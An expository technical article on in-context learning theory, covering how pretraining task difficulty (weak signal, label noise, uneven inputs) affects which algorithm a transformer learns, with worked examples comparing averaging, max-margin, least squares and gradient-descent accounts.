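# How task difficulty shapes which algorithm a model learns in context

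## Learning from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations, followed by another French word, will usually translate that word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares the examples to temporary training data. The examples change only the network's internal activity while it processes the prompt.

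Ordinary text mixes many tasks, so researchers mostly study in-context learning in a simpler setting. They generate many pretraining tasks, all small learning problems of the same general kind, such as telling two clouds of points apart. For each task, they build a prompt from labeled context examples and an unlabeled query. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts the query labels well across these prompts. The researchers then fix the weights and test the model on new tasks.

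A trained model's in-context procedure is the rule it uses to turn context examples and a query into a prediction. As Zhang, Frei and Bartlett note in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), an ordinary least-squares program also takes in a dataset and returns predictions. But nobody writes the in-context rule in advance. It results from optimisation over training prompts, so different prompts may produce a different rule.

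Suppose a prompt contains three examples in the plane, with (4, 0) and (5, 1) labeled +1 and (0, −2) labeled −1. The query, (1, −1), is closest to the negative example, but it lies to the right of the origin, like the two positive ones. The examples do not determine the query's label, and reasonable methods give different answers.

### The reference algorithms

One way to identify a model's procedure is to compare its predictions with those of known methods, called reference algorithms. The $N$ context examples have inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$. The matrix $X$ has the inputs as its rows, and the column vector $y$ contains the labels. Nearly all the methods below compute a weight vector $w$ from the examples and label the query by the sign of $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$.

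- Averaging multiplies each input by its label and takes the mean: $w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. In the small prompt this gives $w = (3, 1)$, a score of 2 for the query, and the label +1.
- The max-margin classifier is the shortest $w$ for which $y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1$ holds for every example. Here $w = (\frac14, \frac12)$, the score is −¼, and the label is −1. Only (4, 0) and (0, −2) matter; moving (5, 1) further out along its own direction would change nothing.
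- Logistic regression minimises $\sum_i \log(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i})$. If some line through the origin separates the two classes, as here, no finite $w$ is best, because lengthening a separating $w$ always lowers the loss. Gradient descent from zero sets off in the averaging direction (+1) and in the long run turns towards the max-margin direction (−1).
- Least squares treats the labels as numbers and minimises the squared error: $w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. With fewer examples than dimensions it takes the shortest $w$ that fits exactly. Here the score is about −0.27, so −1.
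- Ridge regression adds a penalty on long weight vectors: $w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. In the small prompt it answers −1 for any $\lambda$ below 8 and +1 for any $\lambda$ above 8.
- Nearest neighbour averages the labels of the $n$ context inputs closest to the query: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} y_i$, where $S$ is the set of those neighbours. One neighbour gives −1; all three give +1.
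- The stored-task predictor keeps the weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ of the pretraining tasks and blends them according to how well each fits the prompt: $w = \sum_m p_m w^{(m)}$, with $p_m$ proportional to $\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top w^{(m)})^2\big)$ and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise.

The formula for the stored-task predictor comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), which calls the predictor the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator. If pretraining had contained two tasks, with weight vectors (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.1), the first would fit the small prompt with a total squared error of 1.04 and the second with 11.24. At a noise variance of 0.25, practically all the weight would go to the first, and the answer would be +1. A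 stored-task predictor is excellent on tasks from its store but can be badly wrong on anything else. The other methods on the list are general predictors, which work out the task from the context examples and need no store of old tasks.

Averaging, max-margin and least squares all label the three context examples correctly, and their predictions differ only on the query. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) deliberately used this kind of difference by giving models regression problems with fewer examples than dimensions. In such problems, many linear rules fit the examples perfectly but make different predictions for a new input.

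Ridge regression also gives a first reason to expect task difficulty to matter. If the true weight vectors come from a standard normal distribution and the labels carry Gaussian noise, the best $\lambda$ equals the variance of that noise. With clean labels that variance is zero, so the best procedure is plain least squares. As the noise grows, so does the best $\lambda$, and the ridge solution turns towards the averaging direction. At least in this textbook case, a model that pretraining pushes towards the best available rule should therefore end up with a different rule on noisy tasks than on clean ones.

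### The first experiments

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) began the practice of training a model from scratch on random tasks and comparing it with such a list. The model was a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with 9.5 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. The tasks were linear functions of 20-dimensional inputs, with numerical labels and no noise. Pretraining ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, so the model was trained on 32 million different functions.

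On functions it had not seen before, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples. Averaging and nearest neighbour did far worse than both. The model could not have achieved this by recalling functions from pretraining, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used there would have left an error of about 0.2.

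Garg and colleagues then changed the tasks. When only three of the 20 weights were nonzero, the new model's error after ten examples was 0.09. Lasso, a relative of least squares that favours weight vectors with many zeros, had a similar error of 0.08, and least squares itself did clearly worse. When the tasks were small decision trees, the model's error after 100 examples was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees. The architecture was the same each time, but the model's procedure changed with the pretraining tasks.

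One of their tests pointed to the trouble this can cause. They took the model trained on clean linear tasks and added noise to the labels in its prompts. The model still tracked plain least squares fairly closely, including the bump in error when the numbers of examples and dimensions are about equal. Ridge regression would have done better, but pretraining had not rewarded it.

### From attention to a single matrix

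Experiments of this kind show that a model's predictions resemble those of a known method. To prove which method a model learns, and from which tasks, theorists need a network simple enough to solve mathematically. They get one by simplifying attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the prompt. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the standard form, in which the layer multiplies each position's content by learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (Every position has a query vector, which is different from the query at the end of the prompt.) To update a position, the layer takes the dot product of its query vector with every key vector and rescales these scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses those weights to compute a weighted sum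 of the value vectors.

Softmax makes the mathematics hard, since each weight depends on all the scores at once. Linear attention leaves it out and uses the raw scores as weights. The prompt goes in as a matrix with one column per example and a zero where the query's label is missing:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_N & x_{\text{query}} \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the query and key matrices merged into one matrix $W^{KQ}$, and a matrix $W^V$ for the values, the layer computes

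$$f(E) = E + W^{V} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{N}.$$

The prediction is the bottom-right entry of the output, the slot that held the zero. Only the last row of $W^V$ and the first $d$ columns of $W^{KQ}$ affect that entry, where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. Now set the last row of $W^V$ to zeros followed by a single 1, so that the value of each example is simply its label. In those $d$ columns of $W^{KQ}$, set the bottom row to zero and call the remaining $d \times d$ block $W$. The matrix $EE^\top/N$ sits in the middle of the expression, and all that survives of it is the average of $y_i x_i$. The query's own column adds nothing to this average, because its label slot holds a zero. What remains is

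$$\hat{y} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W\, x_{\text{query}}.$$

The average comes from the prompt, and $W$ comes from pretraining. In the small prompt, the average is (3, 1). If $W$ is the identity matrix, the layer is the averaging classifier and outputs +1. If pretraining instead produces a $W$ that multiplies the second coordinate by 4, the score is 3 − 4 = −1, so the layer outputs −1.

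We can also read the formula as one step of gradient descent on the squared error, since a step from $w = 0$ yields a multiple of the same average. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, built a linear attention layer that performs exactly this step, and found that layers trained on linear regression learn matching weights. On this reading, $W$ is a learned step size that may differ between directions.

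Setting parts of the matrices to zero may look like cheating, but for regression it is what training does anyway. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a suitable starting point, ends with those blocks at zero. It also ends with $W$ proportional to the inverse of

$$\Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries and $N$ is the length of the pretraining prompts. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, $W$ is a multiple of the identity and the procedure is averaging. If they vary unequally, $W$ roughly undoes the difference. So even here the learned procedure carries the marks of the pretraining data.

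For classification, *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (Frei and Vardi, 2024) imposes the zeros from the start, which makes the training problem convex and therefore much easier to analyse. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) merges the key and query matrices in the same way. In *In-context classification*, Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026) keep one extra term, which depends on the average label, and find that it carries no information about the task. They also trained a linear layer without constraining its matrices, and its outputs closely matched the theory for the reduced formula. The outputs of a trained softmax layer were only roughly similar and varied noticeably less.

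The formula is also limited because it uses the context examples only through their average, so two prompts of the same length with the same average get the same prediction for every query. The max-margin classifier depends on the few examples nearest the boundary, and no choice of $W$ can reproduce it on every prompt. Harder pretraining tasks can change $W$ in this model, but switching to a different kind of rule would need softmax, more layers or both.

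### The question Frei and Vardi left open

According to *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), the question of which algorithms transformers run in context for supervised learning has "a fairly complete answer", namely least squares and variants of gradient descent. That seems right for linear regression, where most of the work has been done, but it is less convincing for classification, which Rysmakhanov and colleagues judge is not yet understood in comparable detail.

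Frei and Vardi's theorems on classification assume easy pretraining tasks, in which the two classes lie far apart relative to the noise and every label is correct. They ask whether "more difficult or noisy data" in pretraining would lead to a "qualitatively different algorithm". They expect the analysis to change a good deal, because their proof relies on a $W$ that classifies every pretraining query correctly by a margin. If the labels contain random errors, such a $W$ may not exist. If it does, the model has memorised wrong labels, and it is unclear whether it could generalise at all.

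Which procedure a model uses matters because procedures that give the same results on the training data can give different results elsewhere, as averaging and max-margin do at the point (1, −1). Low pretraining error is therefore not enough to predict how a model will respond to an unfamiliar prompt. Knowing its procedure is one way to predict this.

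## How to tell which procedure a model is using

Saying that a trained model "uses least squares" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the model makes the same predictions as least squares on prompts like those in pretraining. A stronger claim is that it makes the same predictions on every possible prompt. The strongest is that the network's layers carry out the steps of a least-squares calculation in order.

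A model that matches a procedure on familiar prompts may not match it on others. Suppose the second coordinate of every pretraining input is zero. Least squares and a procedure that ignores the second coordinate then make identical predictions throughout pretraining, but their predictions differ when a prompt uses that coordinate. Even a match on every prompt doesn't show how the model computes its predictions. One program can solve the least-squares equations by inverting a matrix, while another starts from $w = 0$ and takes small gradient steps until $w$ stops changing. They give the same answers, but their intermediate results are very different.

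### A prompt with two examples

Even the weakest claim is easy to test badly, because many prompts do not distinguish between the candidate algorithms. For a prompt with only two context examples, (4, 0) labeled +1 and (1, −1) labeled −1, the reference algorithms behave as follows.

| Procedure | Weight vector | Label at (2, −1) | Label at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (1.5, 0.5) | +1 | +1 |
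| Max-margin | (0.25, 1.25) | −1 | +1 |
| Least squares | (0.25, 1.25) | −1 | +1 |
| Nearest neighbour | none | −1 | −1 |

Two queries are enough to distinguish averaging, max-margin and nearest neighbour. Averaging labels (2, −1) differently from the other two methods, and nearest neighbour labels (1, 1) differently from the other two. Averaging also mislabels one of the context examples, (1, −1). It gives this example a score of 1, and so the label +1, because the longer vector (4, 0) outweighs it in the average.

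Max-margin and least squares have the same weight vector on this prompt, so no query can separate them. Least squares fits both labels exactly, and the max-margin rule puts both examples at the minimum allowed score. Examples at that minimum are called support vectors. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) shows that the max-margin rule coincides with the shortest exact fit precisely when every example is a support vector. According to *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020), every example is a support vector with high probability once the dimension reaches roughly $n \log n$ for $n$ examples, if the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions. It is therefore hard to tell the two rules apart by testing a model only on short, high-dimensional prompts.

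Changing the context can make the two procedures give different answers. If we add the point (5, 1) with the label +1, the max-margin rule doesn't change, but the least-squares weights move to about (0.12, 0.76). At the query (6, −1), max-margin then predicts +1 and least squares predicts −1.

Matching a procedure on every query for a single prompt is weak evidence that a model uses that procedure. Suppose the linear attention layer from the previous section has a matrix $W$ that multiplies the first coordinate by 1/6 and the second by 5/2. On the two-example prompt, $W$ turns the average (1.5, 0.5) into (0.25, 1.25), so the layer matches the max-margin rule on every query. But on the three-example prompt from that section, the same layer gives −1 at (3, −1), where max-margin gives +1.

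### Gradient descent or least squares

Most of the debate about how to identify a model's procedure has been about regression. Garg and colleagues compared only predictions, and Akyürek and colleagues found close matches with gradient descent, ridge regression and exact least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues went further and proposed that transformers learn in context by gradient descent.

Gradient descent, however, can produce different predictors. On the two-example prompt, the first step from zero gives the averaging direction, and further steps converge to the least-squares solution. With half the mean squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, the predicted label at (2, −1) is +1 for the first eight steps and −1 from the ninth onwards. A claim that a model runs gradient descent must therefore specify the number of steps and the step size to give a definite prediction.

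Von Oswald and colleagues specified both for a single linear attention layer. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step, using the best step size, on 10,000 new tasks with ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions. The predictions and their sensitivity to small changes in the query agreed. When they stretched the inputs or the tasks' weight vectors beyond the training range, the layer and the gradient step got worse together. They also averaged the trained weights, after a simple rescaling, with those of their hand-built layer, and the loss did not change. Finally, they applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to be applied once, and with a damped step size the loss fell just as it does in gradient descent. These tests bear on all three claims and are strong evidence that this one layer uses gradient descent.

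Deeper linear models performed better than gradient descent with one plain gradient step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Later papers described the procedure differently. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) describes each layer as a complicated form of gradient descent with something like momentum.

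Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, read a rule directly from the weights. They trained linear transformers to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They then removed attention heads and rounded the weights for as long as this did not hurt performance. One head per layer was enough, and its weight matrices were nearly diagonal. For regression, with the context inputs as the rows of $X$ and the labels in $y$, each layer computes

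$$X \leftarrow X - \eta\rho\, X X^\top X, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \gamma\rho\, X X^\top y,$$

where $\rho$ is one over the square of the largest singular value of $X$ (the most that $X$ can stretch a vector), $\eta$ is about 1 and $\gamma$ about 1.9. The update of $y$ is a gradient step, which leaves in $y$ only the part of the labels that the step has not explained. The update of $X$ shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, until all directions vary about equally. Plain gradient descent is slow when they vary unequally, so this makes the next step more effective. As a result, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the imbalance.

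The extracted rule reproduced the transformers' activations (the numbers passed from one layer to the next) layer by layer, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006, which is direct evidence about the internal computation. Lutz and colleagues point out that the rule is the same as GD++ and resembles the Newton–Schulz method, a second-order procedure for inverting matrices. So for linear attention, the evidence supports a single rule, and the dispute over whether it is gradient descent or a second-order method is largely about what to call it.

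### Where standard transformers depart from the algorithms

Transformers with softmax behave differently. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a GPT-2-type transformer on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, with all training inputs drawn from a random ten-dimensional subspace. The model did well on new prompts from that subspace but failed badly on prompts from the ten perpendicular dimensions, whereas least squares works equally well on both. When inputs mixed familiar and unfamiliar components, the model's errors also differed from those of least squares applied to the familiar components alone, so it was not just ignoring the unfamiliar directions.

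This rules out a match on all prompts, but it is weaker evidence about prompts like those in pretraining. The weights that process the ten unused directions never receive a useful training signal during pretraining, so a network could carry out least squares inside the subspace and still fail outside it. Hill and colleagues found very similar results when they restricted the tasks' weight vectors and let the inputs vary freely. In that setup, the best rule for the training tasks ignores the other ten directions, so a well-trained model should fail on tasks that use them.

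The other finding is that, on familiar prompts with more examples than dimensions, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude below the model's. With noiseless labels, least squares is then exact up to rounding, so the model could be very accurate and still have a much larger error. Least squares may remain a good description for someone who only wants to predict the model's answers to a few decimal places.

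They also looked at the activations just before the output. On familiar prompts, these varied mostly along the same two directions. About 94% of prompts from the training subspace fell inside a region fitted to this pattern, compared with 19% from the perpendicular subspace. In a model trained on all 20 dimensions, more than 90% of each kind fell inside. A check like this can flag prompts on which an apparent match is likely to fail, even though it doesn't identify the algorithm.

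In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) used precision to test whether transformers run an iterative algorithm. If each layer performs one step of such an algorithm, adding layers should keep reducing the error. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on systems of 20 equations in five unknowns. The error at first fell faster than gradient descent's, but it was nearly the same with 32 layers as with 64. It levelled off near $10^{-8}$, about a million times the error that gradient descent eventually reaches.

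Another test used target values ten times larger than in training. Gradient descent starting from zero gives predictions proportional to the targets, so its squared error can grow only a hundredfold, but the error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of $10^8$. I can't reconcile that with a faithful gradient descent routine, even an imprecise one.

The architecture is the likely cause. Gradient descent needs exact multiplication, which linear attention performs by design, but Liu and colleagues proved that a single layer of softmax attention cannot even square a number exactly for all inputs. They trained a three-layer linear attention model to imitate one gradient step, using a training method built for high precision. When they applied the model repeatedly, the error fell to around $10^{-13}$. Although they had to teach the model the step explicitly, the result fits the pattern so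 far that the gradient descent account is accurate for linear attention and approximate at best for softmax.

### Same answers, different insides

Small models show how loosely the answers constrain the computation. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, studied the fitting of a straight line, where least squares has a simple formula:

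$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(x_{\text{query}} - \bar x).$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and labels, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the labels. The formula needs a division, which gradient descent avoids by repeating multiplications and additions. But many transformers contain layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its standard deviation. Hagiwara built a two-layer model with linear attention that computes the averages in the first layer and uses normalisation to divide by $V$ in the second. A model trained to output the least-squares answer, with a penalty on large weights, used this construction. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), an earlier version of the experiment, one training run seems not to have used the division. The architecture and tasks were the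 same, so different runs may arrive at different solvers.

A model may not use the procedure it was trained to imitate. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that is trained to copy a gradient descent step on logistic regression but learns normalised gradient descent, which rescales the step.

Looking inside the network helps, but several explanations may fit there too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different parts of the network that could each compute the function alone, and each part could be consistently interpreted as a circuit of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms by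 changing the network's internal states, and the effects perfectly matched the predictions of both. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation, and propose testing whether two models share an interpretation without specifying what it is.

An "exclusive or" has only four cases to get right, so many rival explanations can fit it. A short formula that reproduces real-valued activations at every layer, as in the linear transformers of Lutz and colleagues, is much less likely to match by accident. Even so, one successful fit is not enough to identify a model's procedure convincingly.

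### A symmetry probe for classification

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of extraction to classification with softmax attention. Each task has three classes, each with a random direction in seven dimensions. The inputs are Gaussian, and each belongs to the class whose direction it aligns with best. The classes have no gap between them, so some inputs lie very close to a boundary. The prompts contain 64 context examples. The models have one, two or five layers, each consisting only of a single attention head. Their accuracy was competitive with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

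The trained weights showed little visible structure, and the researchers suspected that this was partly due to the arbitrary choice of coordinates. Renumbering the seven features or renaming the three classes does not change the problem, but a network can still treat feature 2 differently from feature 5 internally. So they trained a second set of models in which every layer randomly shuffles the features and classes, applies attention, and then undoes the shuffle. The shuffle has to be new each time because the weights could absorb a fixed one.

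The weights of these models were far more regular. After some further simplification, each layer follows a short rule. If $X$ holds the current features of the context examples and $Y$ their current class labels (centred so that each row sums to zero), then

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\alpha X X^\top + \gamma Y Y^\top\big), \qquad X \leftarrow X + \alpha' A X, \qquad Y \leftarrow Y + \gamma' A Y.$$

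The matrix $A$ measures how similar the examples are in both features and labels. Each example moves towards a weighted average of the examples similar to it. The query moves the same way, and its label, which starts at zero, builds up from the labels of the examples it attends to. Unlike gradient descent, which keeps the data fixed and improves a classifier, this procedure changes the data and has no separate weight vector.

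In the first layer, the two-example prompt's query label is still zero, so only the inner products of the features matter. For the query (2, −1), they are 8 with the positive example and 3 with the negative one. For (1, 1), they are 4 and 0. With a positive $\alpha$, the first layer pushes the prediction towards +1 for both queries, as averaging does.

Lutz and colleagues compared the shuffled models with ordinary ones on the probability given to the correct class, the effect of small changes in the query, and the influence of each context example. The correlation was above 0.95 for the effect of query changes and about 0.8 for the influence of the examples. With predictions averaged over five training runs, the models' probabilities agreed almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.98). The short rule agreed less closely with the ordinary models, at about 0.9.

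These checks compare behaviour, so they cannot prove that the ordinary models follow the same steps internally. On the two-example prompt, max-margin and least squares would match perfectly on all three checks, because small changes to the query or to either example affect both rules identically. Such coincidences are much less likely with 64 examples in seven dimensions, and the probe provides good evidence that the short rule approximates what the ordinary models compute, but weaker evidence about how they compute it.

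The researchers also proved that the rule can amplify a small initial advantage. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the query's smallest inner product with any context example of the correct class, minus its largest with any example of a wrong class, after $\ell$ layers. The theorem takes the four constants as fixed and positive, with the label term dominating the similarity between context examples. It also assumes that the context classes are well separated, that $\Delta_0$ is positive, and that

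$$\alpha \Delta_0 \ge \log K + \log\!\big(1 + 2/\tilde\Delta_0\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\tilde\Delta_0$ is the smaller of $\Delta_0$ and the corresponding margin among the context examples. Then

$$\Delta_\ell \ge (1 + \alpha')^{\ell}\, \Delta_0.$$

After enough layers, the correct class also leads every other class in the query's label by at least $(1+\gamma')^\ell/2$. With $\alpha' = 0.08$, the value in one of their simulations, five layers multiply the initial margin by at least 1.47. (This is the margin for a single prompt, not the margin by which Frei and Vardi's $W$ classifies the pretraining queries.) Softmax depends on absolute differences between scores, so a larger $\Delta_\ell$ concentrates the query's attention on the correct class.

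The theorem requires every context example of the correct class to align better with the query than any example of another class. The training prompts, which have 64 Gaussian inputs and no gap between classes, will rarely meet this condition. The theorem explains how the rule succeeds on easy prompts, but not why the trained models also do well on hard ones.

A better test is whether the rule predicts something new. Under the rule, unlabeled inputs can also move towards their neighbours, so Lutz and colleagues expected adding them to improve accuracy. They pushed the classes slightly apart and trained a model on prompts with eight labeled examples and varying numbers of unlabeled ones. Accuracy rose from about 75% with no unlabeled examples to over 80% with 120. Logistic regression and the support vector machine did not improve, because they cannot use unlabeled inputs.

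They recovered the same form of rule when they retrained the models with 30% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. This bears directly on Frei and Vardi's question about noisy pretraining data, but the shuffling limits what it can show. A layer that must work under every renumbering of features and classes can have only one value on the diagonal and one elsewhere within each block of its weight matrices. Much of the rule's form therefore comes from this constraint, whatever the tasks. Each layer's four constants can still vary, which can change how much the model relies on features or labels and how sharply it focuses on the most similar examples. Whether noise produces a "qualitatively different algorithm" thus depends partly on whether a change in those constants counts as one.

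## What makes a task difficult

Frei and Vardi ask what happens when pretraining data are "more difficult", but a task can be difficult in at least six ways. Each is measured differently, and a longer prompt helps with some much more than others.

| Source of difficulty | Measure | Do more context examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Signal strength R | Only down to a minimum error that depends on R |
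| Label noise | Share p of flipped labels | Yes for the true classes, but nothing predicts the flips |
| Few examples for the dimension | M context examples against d dimensions | Yes |
| Badly conditioned inputs | How weakly the inputs vary in their weakest direction | Yes |
| Complex or rough functions | Smoothness, number of relevant directions | Yes, but often slowly |
| Computational hardness | Steps that a given kind of learner needs | Often not |

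Task diversity is a property of the training set, not of an individual task, so it is not on this list. Adding new tasks makes the set more diverse but doesn't change how hard each existing task is. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, likewise treat coverage and tail behaviour (how common extreme cases are) as features of the pretraining distribution. A later section covers the separate effect of the number of distinct pretraining tasks on the learned procedure.

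### Weak signal

Frei and Vardi's tasks show the effect of a weak signal most clearly. Each task has a random centre $\mu$ at distance $R$ from the origin. Inputs labeled +1 scatter around $\mu$ and inputs labeled −1 around $-\mu$, with noise of variance 1 in every direction.

Multiplying an input by its label gives $\mu$ plus noise. The average over $M$ context examples is therefore $\mu + \varepsilon/\sqrt{M}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The query times its true label is $\mu + \varepsilon'$, with fresh noise $\varepsilon'$. The averaging classifier is right when the inner product of these two vectors is positive. With $g$ standing for a standard normal number, that inner product is

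$$R^2 \;+\; R\sqrt{1+\tfrac1M}\; g \;+\; \frac{\langle \varepsilon, \varepsilon'\rangle}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

The signal is $R^2$. The middle term has a typical size of about $R$ and comes mostly from the noise in the query. The last term has a typical size of $\sqrt{d/M}$ and comes from the noise in the average combined with the noise in the query, with every dimension adding to it. The error is small only if $R^2$ is much larger than both terms, so its ratios to them, $R$ and $R^2\sqrt{M/d}$, must both be large. The probability that a normal variable is more than $t$ standard deviations from its mean falls roughly as $\exp(-t^2/2)$, so the squares of these ratios appear in the exponent of the error.

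Giraud and Verzelen (2018), in *Partial recovery bounds for clustering with the relaxed K-means*, proved that no method beats averaging on these tasks. All directions of $\mu$ are equally likely in advance, so the more probable label for the query is the one that makes the sum of all the labeled inputs longer. That label is the sign of the query's inner product with the average. They also proved that the error of this best rule is at least

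$$c\,\exp\!\Big(-c'\min\Big\{R^2,\ \frac{M R^4}{d}\Big\}\Big)$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $c'$. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, state the bound in this notation and draw out its consequences:

- If $R$ is far below 1, the task is impossible. The term $R^2$ keeps the exponent near zero however large $M$ is. Even a model that knew $\mu$ exactly would mislabel 46% of queries at $R = 0.1$, because the two classes overlap almost completely.
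- If $R$ lies between 1 and $d^{1/4}$, a small error requires $MR^4/d$ to be at least some constant, so the model needs about $d/R^4$ examples.
- If $R$ is above $d^{1/4}$, then $d/R^4$ is less than 1, and a constant number of examples is enough.

With $d = 10{,}000$, the border $d^{1/4}$ is 10. The numbers of examples in the table leave out constants. The table also gives the averaging classifier's error with exactly that many examples, calculated using a normal approximation to the sum above.

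| R | Signal-to-noise ratio $R/\sqrt d$ | Examples, $d/R^4$ | Error with that many | Error if $\mu$ is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 24% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 625 | 19% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 16 | 16% | below 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 16% | below 0.0001% |

Learning begins to work at $d/R^4$ examples, but a low error takes several times as many. With $5d/R^4$ examples, the error would be about 7% at $R = 2$, 2% at $R = 5$ and 1.5% at $R = 10$. Adding examples stops helping once $M$ passes roughly $d/R^2$, where noise in the query becomes the main obstacle.

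Tasks with the same signal-to-noise ratio can differ in difficulty. A task with $R = 1$ in 100 dimensions has the same ratio, 0.1, as the last row of the table, but it needs about 100 examples instead of one, and its error never falls below 16%.

The ratio of examples to dimensions can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. At $R = 5$, a model sees 16 examples in 10,000 dimensions. The noise in their average has length about 25, while the centre has length 5, yet the average labels 84% of queries correctly. In linear regression with as many examples and dimensions, and inputs that vary equally in all directions, least squares would recover under 0.2% of the squared length of the weight vector. Classifying a query requires only the sign of one inner product, which takes much less information than recovering the whole vector.

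Difficulty also depends on what a model already knows. Magen and Vardi show that if the centres of all tasks lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace, and the learner knows that subspace, then $k$ replaces $d$ in the bound. With $k = 100$ and $R = 2$, the bound falls from 625 examples to about six. A model can't learn the subspace from a single prompt, but it can learn it from many pretraining tasks, so the same task can be hard for an untrained learner and easy for a pretrained one.

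These counts matter less to which procedure a model learns than the fact that averaging is the best rule at both $R = 2$ and $R = 100$. So when the centres are equally likely to point in any direction and the labels are correct, a weak signal gives a model no statistical reason to learn a different rule.

### Label noise

Frei and Vardi separate label noise from signal strength by flipping each context label with probability $p$. The average estimates $(1-2p)\mu$ instead of $\mu$, and averaging needs about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many examples. Flipping a quarter of the labels quadruples the number needed, from about 16 to about 64 at $R = 5$. However strong the signal, more than one example is always necessary because a single label may be wrong.

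A weak signal and flipped labels also limit accuracy in different ways. A weak signal makes the classes overlap, so some queries look as if they belong to the wrong class, and no rule can classify them all correctly. A good rule can still find the true classes when labels in the context are flipped at random. It will appear wrong on a share $p$ of the queries only if the query labels used for scoring also contain flips.

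Unlike a weak signal, label noise changes which rule is best. If the classes lie far apart, an example with a flipped label stands out because multiplying it by its label puts it opposite most of the others. The ideal rule discounts or reverses such an example, whereas averaging gives it full weight. Frei and Vardi's phrase "more difficult or noisy data" therefore covers two changes with different implications for the learned procedure.

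### Inputs that vary unevenly

In regression, difficulty can come from the inputs alone. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, studied a linear attention layer that estimates the weight vector of a noiseless linear task. They define the hardness of a task with input covariance $\Lambda$ as

$$H = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda)},$$

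the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance in their weakest direction. If the inputs barely vary in some direction, the examples carry little information about the weight there.

With ten equal eigenvalues, $H$ is 10. With the long-tailed spectrum 1, ½, ⅓, …, 1/10, the trace is about 2.93 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, so $H$ is about 29. Rescaling all the inputs by the same factor doesn't change $H$ in either case.

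The measure comes from a bound on the expected squared error of the estimated weights. For pretraining prompts of length $N$, test prompts of length $M$, and true weights from a standard normal distribution, the error is at most

$$\frac{d}{N^2}(1+H)^2 + \frac{d}{M}(1+H).$$

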